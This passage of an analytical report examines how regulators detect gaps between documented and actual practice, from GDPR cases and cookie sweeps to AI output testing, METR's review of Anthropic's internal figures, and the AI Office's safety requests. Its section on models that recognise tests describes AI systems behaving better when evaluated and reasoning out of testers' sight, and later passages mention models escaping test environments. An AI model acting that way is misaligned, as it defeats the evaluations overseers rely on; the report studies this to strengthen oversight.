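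The BfDI's largest case concerned a similar gap in how a company supervised its partners. Vodafone sells many of its German contracts through partner agencies, which run shops under its brand and use its systems. Their agreements with Vodafone bound them to rules on customer data, but dishonest agency employees invented contracts or changed existing ones at customers' expense. The BfDI found that Vodafone had not properly vetted and monitored the agencies. It fined the company €15 million for this failure and issued a separate warning over weaknesses in its sales systems, according to the authority's press release (BfDI (2025)).

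A second fine, of €30 million, was for weaknesses in how Vodafone checked customers' identities when they used its online portal together with its telephone hotline. These weaknesses let outsiders obtain other people's eSIM profiles, the digital equivalent of a SIM card. Someone with a victim's eSIM profile can receive the security codes that banks and other services send to the victim's phone number.

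The authority had been investigating Vodafone for years, according to heise online's *BfDI record fines*. It decided the case on 10 March 2025 and announced the decision in June.

Accounts differ on what started the case. PPC Land reports that the BfDI acted on outside information rather than a formal complaint, but 2B Advice's *BfDI imposes fines of 45 million euros on Vodafone* (2025) traces the case to "numerous complaints" about fraudulent contracts. Both may be right, since defrauded customers could have complained to Vodafone or the police, and someone else could then have alerted the BfDI. The BfDI's press release doesn't settle the question or mention a breach notification from Vodafone.

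The BfDI had known for some time that telephone identity checks were a weak point in the industry. When it fined another provider, 1&1, over the same kind of problem in 2019, it said it was also examining other telecoms companies' procedures, based on its own findings, tips and customer complaints (BfDI). It didn't name the companies, so Vodafone may or may not have been among them.

The BfDI praised Vodafone for cooperating without restriction once the investigation was under way, and for disclosing facts that incriminated it. The company also replaced some of its systems, dropped the partners it had identified as fraudulent and paid both fines in full. In this case, as in TikTok's, the company itself may have been the most productive source of evidence. Vodafone had less to gain from denial, because the fraud had victims who knew they had not signed anything.

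After Vodafone described its improvements, the BfDI announced a follow-up check of whether they work in practice. According to PPC Land, the BfDI planned the check for 2026. A company can satisfy an order to improve supervision by adopting a new audit manual, and only a later visit shows whether anyone uses it.

### Testing the product from outside

An authority can also use a product as a customer would and record what happens. Denmark's authority could see from the sign-up process that the public broadcaster DR required people to give their names to create an online account. It reprimanded DR in 2025 because the names weren't necessary, according to the EDPB. Italy's authority tested the age checks of the chatbot Replika, and France's has based large cookie fines on its own visits to websites.

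Websites are the easiest products to test this way. Sites that track visitors usually use cookies, small files stored in the visitor's browser, where an inspector can see them. To check whether a site respects a refusal, the inspector clicks "reject" and looks at which cookies appear.

The EDPB offers a free tool for auditing websites. Officials can visit a site through the tool and use it to prepare, carry out and evaluate the audit. A version released in September 2025 lets colleagues share audits and reference databases through a common server. Once an authority has worked out what a cookie does, it should therefore not have to do so again for the next site.

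The clearest data on what such tests achieve comes from the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in national law after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), first wrote to 53 of the country's 100 most popular websites about violations, according to Slaughter and May's *The ICO’s cookie focus is extending to ad tech*. By January 2025 it had assessed the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them. It then announced it would extend the sweep to the top 1,000 (ICO (2025)).

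The ICO tested whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor had made a choice, whether it set them without consent, and whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them. It published the results in December 2025 (ICO, 2025).

| Result for the 1,000 most visited UK websites | Number |
|---|---|
| Passed without any intervention | 415 |
| Failed at first, then passed | 564 |
| Still failing at the latest test | 21 |

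The share of sites passing rose from 41.5% to 97.9%. The ICO did most of this work by sending letters listing what was wrong. Where a letter had no effect, it opened an investigation. In 17 cases, or about one for every 34 sites that failed, it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that an order may follow. By comparison, the ICO's investigation of one company, Sky Betting and Gaming, over its cookies took nearly two years, according to Slaughter and May.

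The ICO also approached companies that supply cookie banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and the suppliers changed their products so that the options they offer comply by default. One change by a supplier can correct hundreds of sites, including some that the ICO never tested.

The 97.9% result is impressive, but it combines each site's most recent test, so a site that passed in the spring might have failed by December. The ICO also had no comparison group, so some of the sites might have improved without a letter. Tim Capel, its interim director of regulatory supervision, warned that sites might go back to their old practices if they thought nobody was watching. The ICO plans to keep testing them periodically.

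A company can't pass a live test with documents alone, but it can pass by complying only in the areas tested. The ICO's three checks concern advertising cookies in a browser. They would miss a site that respects the visitor's choice about cookies but sends data from its own servers to an advertiser, because that transfer doesn't go through the browser. A test of this kind also couldn't have shown where TikTok stored its data, because the app works the same way for users whether the servers are in Singapore or China.

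### Logs, databases and code

A regulator has to examine the systems that run a product to see what happens behind it. This method relies less on what the company says than any other. Access logs record who opened which files and when, permission settings show who can open them, and code shows what a program is built to do.

The EDPB summarises two Croatian cases from late 2025 that involved facts of this sort. In one, a bank's mobile app scanned customers' phones and sent a list of their installed apps to the bank's central database. This affected 433,922 people, and the authority fined the bank €1.5 million. In the other, a telecoms company gave a contractor in Serbia administrator rights over a database of 847,862 customers without the required contract or a risk assessment, and was fined €4.5 million. An official could have noticed the missing contract by checking documents, but would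 have had to look at the permission settings to learn that the contractor could open the entire database.

Technical evidence can also be incomplete or misleading. The company decides what its systems log and how long it keeps the records, and an official who doesn't know the systems may request the wrong records. If the company exports the logs itself, the regulator still relies on the company's word that the export is complete. The code an inspector reads may also differ from the version that users had. Inspectors can reduce these risks by extracting the records themselves and comparing them with evidence from outside the company, such as the traffic an app sends from a test phone.

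Checking what companies really do with data takes skills that lawyers don't usually have. An EDPB training event in October 2025, with 50 participants from 24 countries, offered a workshop on analysing software development kits, the ready-made components that many developers include in their apps. These kits often send data to the companies that made them, and sometimes the app's developer doesn't fully understand what they send. The developer may therefore write an inaccurate privacy statement in good faith, and only examining the app will expose the error.

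### How common the gaps are

Academic researchers have applied the same outside tests to far more websites and apps than any authority has. Most of the large studies predate 2025, so they describe an earlier state of the web.

In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) examined European websites that used the advertising industry's standard system for recording consent. They tested 560 sites in depth and found at least one suspected violation on 54%. Some sites recorded consent before the visitor had chosen, and 27 recorded it even after the visitor had refused.

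Later studies automated more of the work. *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, 2022) found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of almost 30,000 sites. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) used software to make choices in the cookie notices of 97,000 sites popular in the EU, then compared those choices with the cookies the sites set. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably still collected data from visitors who refused.

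Nguyen, Backes and colleagues (2021), in *Share First, Ask Later (or Never?)*, opened 86,163 Android apps without agreeing to anything and recorded what the apps sent. About 29% sent personal data to other companies. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared iPhone apps with the privacy labels that developers write for Apple's App Store. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained at least one tracking component.

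| Measurement | Sample | Apparent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues, 2020 | 560 European websites | 54% had at least one |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | 86,163 Android apps | 29% sent personal data without consent |
| Bollinger and colleagues, 2022 | Almost 30,000 websites | 94.7% had at least one |
| Kollnig and colleagues, 2022 | iPhone apps labelled as collecting no data | About 80% contained a tracking component |
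| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2024 | Websites with an option to refuse, from a set of 97,000 | 65.4% probably ignored a refusal |
| ICO, 2025 | 1,000 most visited UK websites | 58.5% failed the first check |

The percentages vary so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Bollinger and colleagues included faults that are real but often minor, such as a wrong description of a cookie's purpose. Bouhoula and colleagues used software to predict each cookie's purpose, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. A tracking component in an app shows only that the app could send data. None of these researchers could decide whether a practice was illegal.

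The ICO's figure is the most recent of the six and probably the most reliable. A regulator set the criteria, and nearly all the sites that failed changed their practices when challenged, which they would have had less reason to do if those practices were defensible. But the figure covers the most visited sites, which have more lawyers and attract more scrutiny than most, so the figure for ordinary websites could well be higher.

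Both academic and official measurements show far more visible violations than cases. The national figures that the EDPB reports add up to 2,161 fines in 2025 for GDPR violations of every kind across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Nguyen and colleagues found 24,838 apps that sent personal data without consent. Even if each of those fines had gone to a different one of these apps, more than nine in ten of the apps would not have been fined.

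The comparison isn't exact, because the apps date from several years earlier, one company may publish many of them, and an authority can correct a practice without a fine, as the ICO did with hundreds of websites. But these factors don't explain the whole difference. A company whose website or app breaks the rules in a way anyone could observe is unlikely to be fined in a given year, unless an authority happens to run a sweep that includes it.

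All of these rates cover violations visible from outside the company. No comparable figure exists for practices hidden inside companies, such as TikTok's storage of data in China or Vodafone's supervision of its partners. Hidden violations may be rarer, because many websites break the cookie rules out of carelessness and copy the same faulty banner. Or they may be more common, because few people can notice them.

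## How far the same methods can detect gaps in AI practice

The UK's ICO checked a thousand websites for cookie violations from outside the companies, but the Irish DPC learned about TikTok's servers in China only because TikTok told it. AI companies' practices also vary in how visible they are to outsiders. Anyone with an account can test what a chatbot writes, but finding out which safety tests the developer ran before release requires access to its records. Outsiders may not even know that an unreleased model exists while the company's staff are using it.

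GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates "behavioural evidence", which comes from observing models, from "process evidence" about how developers work. Developers' internal use of models needs a separate category, because a regulator can hardly demand records about a model it does not know exists.

| Where the gap is | What a regulator needs to see it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
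| Outputs of a released system | An ordinary account and enough tests | Good for frequent faults, poor for rare ones |
| Development and safety processes | The developer's original records | Fair with those records, poor with published summaries alone |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Access inside the company, or an insider | Poor |

### Outputs that anyone can test

The duty to mark AI-generated images is about as easy to check as a cookie rule. An inspector generates an image and looks for the mark, and software can repeat this for hundreds of products. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for a 2025 paper and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. The companies behind the rest weren't breaking the AI Act, because the marking duty did not yet apply. An authority could now repeat the survey as a sweep and write to the companies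 that fail, as the ICO did with cookies. It would need developers' help with some invisible marks, which inspectors can read only with the developer's own detector.

Text is harder to check because someone has to judge each answer. Several developers publish specifications that describe how their models should behave, and researchers have used language models to judge whether those models comply. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against 118 statements from specifications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all.

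The researchers' main measure is deliberately lenient. Each developer's model answers prompts based on that developer's own document, then judges its own answers. Anthropic's model satisfied its developer's document 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's score is the least informative because the document contained rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, not the Gemini models tested. The researchers also picked prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users encounter a violation.

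Some of the answers marked as failures were arguably good. Under one OpenAI statement, models should respond to dangerous situations with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which they considered too specific, although CPR could save the person's life. A regulator would also have to choose between a rule's wording and its purpose, and a company would contest a finding based on the wording alone.

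Newer models follow their developers' specifications much better. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested seven models against 205 testable rules drawn from Anthropic's document and 197 from OpenAI's. It used Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model and tries to provoke violations, then checked the flagged conversations against the relevant document. The violation rate for Anthropic's rules fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's rules, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the worst violations became less severe. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures don't describe the current ones.

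Developers also test their own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its specification. A regulator could rerun such tests cheaply and compare the results with what the company reports. The regulator would also need tests that the company hasn't seen, since a developer can train a model to pass a known test.

Breaking a specification isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act, which doesn't require companies to publish one. But a regulator could use the same methods to check compliance with any rule about outputs.

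### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system breaks a rule with probability *r* in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *r* is small, a 95% chance of seeing a violation requires about 3/*r* tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

One violation may not be enough to prove a case. For example, under the AI Act's ban on systems for non-consensual sexual images, a regulator may have to show that the output is "reproducible". The regulator would presumably want to see the output at least twice, which takes about 4.7/*r* tests for the same 95% chance.

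| How often the system breaks the rule | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The first row matches the 2.0% violation rate that Petri measured in Sonnet 4.6, so a regulator with a similar tool could detect violations at that rate in an afternoon. Finding a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations takes a serious testing programme.

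Ahmed and colleagues tested each rule with 20 prompts, so a model that passed all 20 could still break that rule in up to about 14% of similar cases, at a 95% confidence level. Their method can compare companies across many rules, but it can't show that a company complies with any particular rule.

Automated judging is also unreliable when faults are rare. If a system breaks a rule once in 100,000 answers, and the judging software wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, 300,000 tests would produce about three real violations and 3,000 false alarms. A person would have to sort through them all.

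Testers need fewer tests if they concentrate on situations where a fault is likely. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to choose between competing values. Violations of model specs were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where the models disagreed most. If a fault that normally appears once in 1,000 tests became 5 to 13 times as common, about 230 to 600 tests would be enough to find it. Such tests don't measure how often users encounter the fault.

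The study also found contradictions and ambiguous wording in the specifications. A model can't follow two conflicting principles, so a company may violate its own badly written specification without having been careless about the model's behaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as it does with customers. Suppose it breaks a rule once in 1,000 ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the tester needs 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 for the same chance of catching a violation. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will catch one.

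Volkswagen wrote software that detected laboratory emissions tests and lowered its diesel cars' emissions during them. Researchers found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. An AI model may also learn to tell tests from real use, even if no one intends it to.

Anthropic tried to make tests of ten models more realistic by rewriting scenarios by hand and by using a classifier to assess their realism. Both methods reduced the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested, but this measure misses any awareness that a model doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves testers with less evidence of why a model acted as it did.

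A regulator has some advantages here over the developer's own testers. It can buy ordinary accounts, send requests that resemble those of real customers, and spread them over weeks. It could also ask the company for a sample of real conversations. Because these have already taken place, the regulator's review cannot affect how the model behaved in them. But they contain personal data, so the regulator would have to handle them under the GDPR.

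Updates also make faults harder to detect, because any change to the model, its instructions or its filters can remove a fault or introduce one. Results from the old version are then weak evidence about the new one, so the authority has to start testing again. Suppose an authority runs 300,000 tests while the company releases four versions, and only one version has a fault, which appears once in 100,000 answers. With 75,000 tests on each version, the authority has a 53% chance of catching the fault, compared with 95% if all 300,000 tests had been run on the faulty version.

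Regulators can find common faults in an AI system's outputs and should be able to prove them. For rare faults, they need either the developer's help, such as access to its monitoring data, or reports from people who encountered the faults.

### Processes that only records can show

Whether a developer ran a promised safety test is a question of fact. An authority with good records could in principle answer it with much more certainty than a question about an AI system's outputs, which can change with the wording of a prompt. New York City's experience suggests that an authority would need to do more than obtain the records.

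Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates or assess staff for promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias each year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

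In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies.

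The cases were "potential" because nobody had yet decided them, and one company could account for several. But even if half turned out to be harmless, the department would have missed most of the rest. It had the legal powers it needed for this work, because the documents were already public. According to the Comptroller, it had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office as its procedures required.

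Complaints did not make up for these weak checks. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The most serious gap concerned employers that published nothing. According to a summary of the Comptroller's findings reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, the department had particular trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. An employer that decides its tool doesn't meet this definition publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that has no tool or one that is breaking the law. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which should help once it has chosen a company to examine.

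The AI Act has a similar weakness wherever a duty depends on how a company classifies its own product. Companies that did the required work badly are easier to find in a sweep of published documents than companies that never started it.

### A dispute over a developer's own framework

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied.

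The group needed no inside information, because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model's release. This kind of check depends on a company publishing its promises and results in detail, so companies that publish less avoid it.

The central disagreement was about what the framework meant, so more records would not have settled it. A private group's allegation has no formal effect under SB 53, since only the attorney general can seek a penalty. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to interpret an ambiguous sentence against the company that wrote it. SB 53 would be easier to enforce if a framework had to state in checkable terms which result triggers which safeguard.

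### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has stronger powers than the New York department. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check whether the provider complies. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means.

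An evaluation can test a developer's claims directly. If a company reports that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack, the Office can send the model such requests and count the refusals. But an evaluation in November can't show whether the developer ran its own tests before a release in June. For that, officials need the raw results, the date of each run and an identifier for the version tested. Forging all of these consistently would be much harder than writing a reassuring summary. If an outside evaluator or a cloud provider took part in the tests, it may hold records that officials could compare with the company's.

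Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. He describes its approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing those risks. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

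The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the safety questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had been contacted.

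The questions covered three safety topics:

- how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI system;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A separate set of requests, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Office can find missing summaries without any technical work, so a sweep suits this task well.

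The safety questions are more ambitious, but on their own they have the same weakness as the EDPB's questionnaire on deletion requests, because they rely on companies' descriptions of themselves. The question about outside evaluators is probably the most useful of the three, because the Office can ask the evaluators the same question.

Companies have to answer the Commission's requests. If one ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. The Office has sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary documents it had found insufficient. Constantin reports that Virkkunen described the questions again on 9 October, in remarks to the Scientific Panel, and that this time the security topic included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

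Whether an isolated test environment has a route to the internet is easier to verify than most questions, because network settings and traffic logs can show it. Reports on the two cases describe requests for information but not yet an evaluation under Article 92. If OpenAI and Anthropic answer only with descriptions of their procedures, the Office will have to ask for the settings and logs to learn whether those procedures worked.

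### Models used only inside the company

Outsiders are least likely to detect a gap when it involves models that the developer has not released. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which gave the evaluator METR unusually broad access in 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up its own research. One part of the threshold is met if the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the pace they would without AI's help. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In a private version that METR was allowed to read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

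METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

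This gap was modest. Anthropic's public statement was literally compatible with its private figures, since a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. A prosecutor relying on SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements would have a difficult case.

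Still, nobody could have found the gap by reading the public report or testing Anthropic's products. METR found it because it could compare the two versions.

METR's access had limits, which Brinsa also describes. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR received internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what staff said.

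Even with these records, METR could not reach a precise answer. In its broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A regulator who finds a server in China can prove where the data is, but a company would have ample grounds to dispute whether it had crossed a threshold that depends on such an estimate.

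Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but it wouldn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound by confidentiality.

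Other outside reviewers get much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review of the August report, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover that its facts are wrong.

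Sometimes the company itself doesn't know in time. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. According to Zinner, it added a week later that this had already occurred. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The forecasts behind that decision are among the material that METR was not allowed to discuss.

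TikTok may not have known what data its servers in China held, and asking a company more questions doesn't help when it doesn't know the answers. For internal AI use, requiring developers to keep records as they go would be more useful. These could show when staff first gained access to a model, what they used it for and which safeguards were running.

### Whether the AI Act reaches unreleased models

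The AI Office could demand such records only if the AI Act applies to the model. Euronews presents the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers cited in Constantin's report argue that the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption.

Companies have good arguments that the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models don't cover models they never release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, that definition excludes any model a company never releases, however capable it is.

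But other provisions would make little sense if the AI Act covered nothing that happens before a model's release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, and according to the preamble, a developer can know this before training is complete. The preamble also says that providers should evaluate such a model before its first release and manage its risks throughout its lifecycle.

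The two sets of provisions can be reconciled if the Office can examine how a company developed and tested a model only after the company releases it. This reading respects the exemption and gives the provisions on early notification and testing some purpose, but it leaves out models that a developer never releases because it considers them too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

The Commission argues that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, which would close much of this gap. A model that helps staff draft emails would probably not qualify, but one that writes most of the code for the next commercial model might count as essential to that product. The company could reply that its engineers would have finished the product without it, only more slowly, and no court has ruled on the point.

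California's SB 53 sets a clearer rule. It requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use of their models in their frameworks, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The state therefore gets some information about internal use without having to argue that a model is on the market. But developers write the summaries themselves, and METR's work at Anthropic showed how much a summary can leave out.

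The legally safest way for the EU's AI Office to find out about an unreleased model is to ask its developer about a released one. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk, so the Office can ask how they protect and monitor those models, and which other systems were used to build or test them. The answers may reveal an unreleased model. The Office could not use this approach with a developer that kept all its most capable models to itself.

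## What data protection authorities have done about AI products

Data protection authorities have been acting against AI products for about five years, much longer than the AI Office has. Most of their actions concern the face recognition service Clearview AI and the chatbots Replika, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek.

### Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells police forces a tool that matches new photographs against them. The New York Times made it widely known in January 2020, and the French authority began receiving complaints that May. Clearview advertised its method and had sent some people the photographs it held of them, so authorities could learn a lot about what it did without seeing its database.

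In November 2021 the French authority ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview didn't respond, and the authority fined it €20 million in October 2022. The Italian and Greek authorities each fined it the same amount that year, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Austria's authority also found Clearview's conduct unlawful but imposed no fine.

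Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It also has no known assets there that an authority could seize. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria in October 2025. There is no public sign that Clearview has deleted Europeans' photographs.

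The UK's data protection regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security bodies, whose work it considered outside the law's reach. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. Even if the regulator wins, it will have to collect the money from a company in the United States.

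### Replika

Replika is a "companion" chatbot made by the American company Luka. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante relied on press reports and its own tests of the app. Some of the chatbot's replies were sexual. New users had to give a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age, and the app did not block users who told the chatbot they were children.

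In June 2023 the Garante suspended its February order against Luka, on conditions that included an age check at sign-up. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Luka had said it excluded minors, but in February 2023 it had no way to do so. The Garante also found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and had given users an inadequate privacy notice. The new age check was still deficient more than two years after the first order.

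This was a clear gap between documented and actual practice, which an official could find by opening an account. The Garante began a separate investigation into how Luka had developed and trained the model behind Replika, but it does not appear to have published a result. No court ruling on the fine appears to be public.

### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press and on 30 March ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

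On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, and on 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met seven. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, lists what changed. OpenAI published a notice about its use of personal data for training, gave people a form for objecting, and showed new users a link to its privacy policy before they signed up. It also began asking for a date of birth, though at first it accepted whatever date the user typed. Later that year it hired a company, Yoti, to check the ages of users in Italy from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

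The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024.

| Violation | Part of the fine |
|---|---|
| No proven legal basis for training, poor privacy information, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach | €320,000 |

More than a third of the fine was for breaking a condition of the 2023 order, which required OpenAI to agree with the Garante on the content of a campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet. Instead, OpenAI bought newspaper advertisements and gave an interview without consulting the Garante. The smallest part of the fine concerned the data breach that had started the case. OpenAI had reported it within 72 hours, but to the Irish DPC, which had no authority over the company at that time.

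The Garante gathered its evidence mainly through two formal requests for information, which covered training. OpenAI replied that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources. But the finding on training depended on the dates of documents, because a company must choose a legal basis before it starts using personal data. OpenAI's risk assessment had a first-draft date of 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and its separate analysis of the legal basis had no date. The Garante concluded that OpenAI couldn't prove it had chosen a legal basis in time. That finding did not settle whether a company may train a model on personal data from public web pages.

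Only one of the charges concerned the model's behaviour. ChatGPT sometimes makes false statements about real people, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The Garante considered this problem far from solved, but it made no finding because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become the company's recognised EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante accepted that the DPC, as lead authority, was responsible for violations still continuing on that date, and kept jurisdiction over those it regarded as finished.

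OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's whole decision. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have sent the entire case, including violations that had already ended, to Ireland's DPC, because the Garante hadn't reached a final decision when the DPC became lead authority. The court didn't consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it never ruled on whether the company had broken the GDPR.

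It is unclear what will happen to the charges now. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the DPC will take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that the DPC can, because OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time of the conduct. If it can't, no authority can punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT in Europe. The Garante said in March that it couldn't decide whether to appeal until it had the court's reasons. These came out on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

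Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also opened investigations in 2023. None had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

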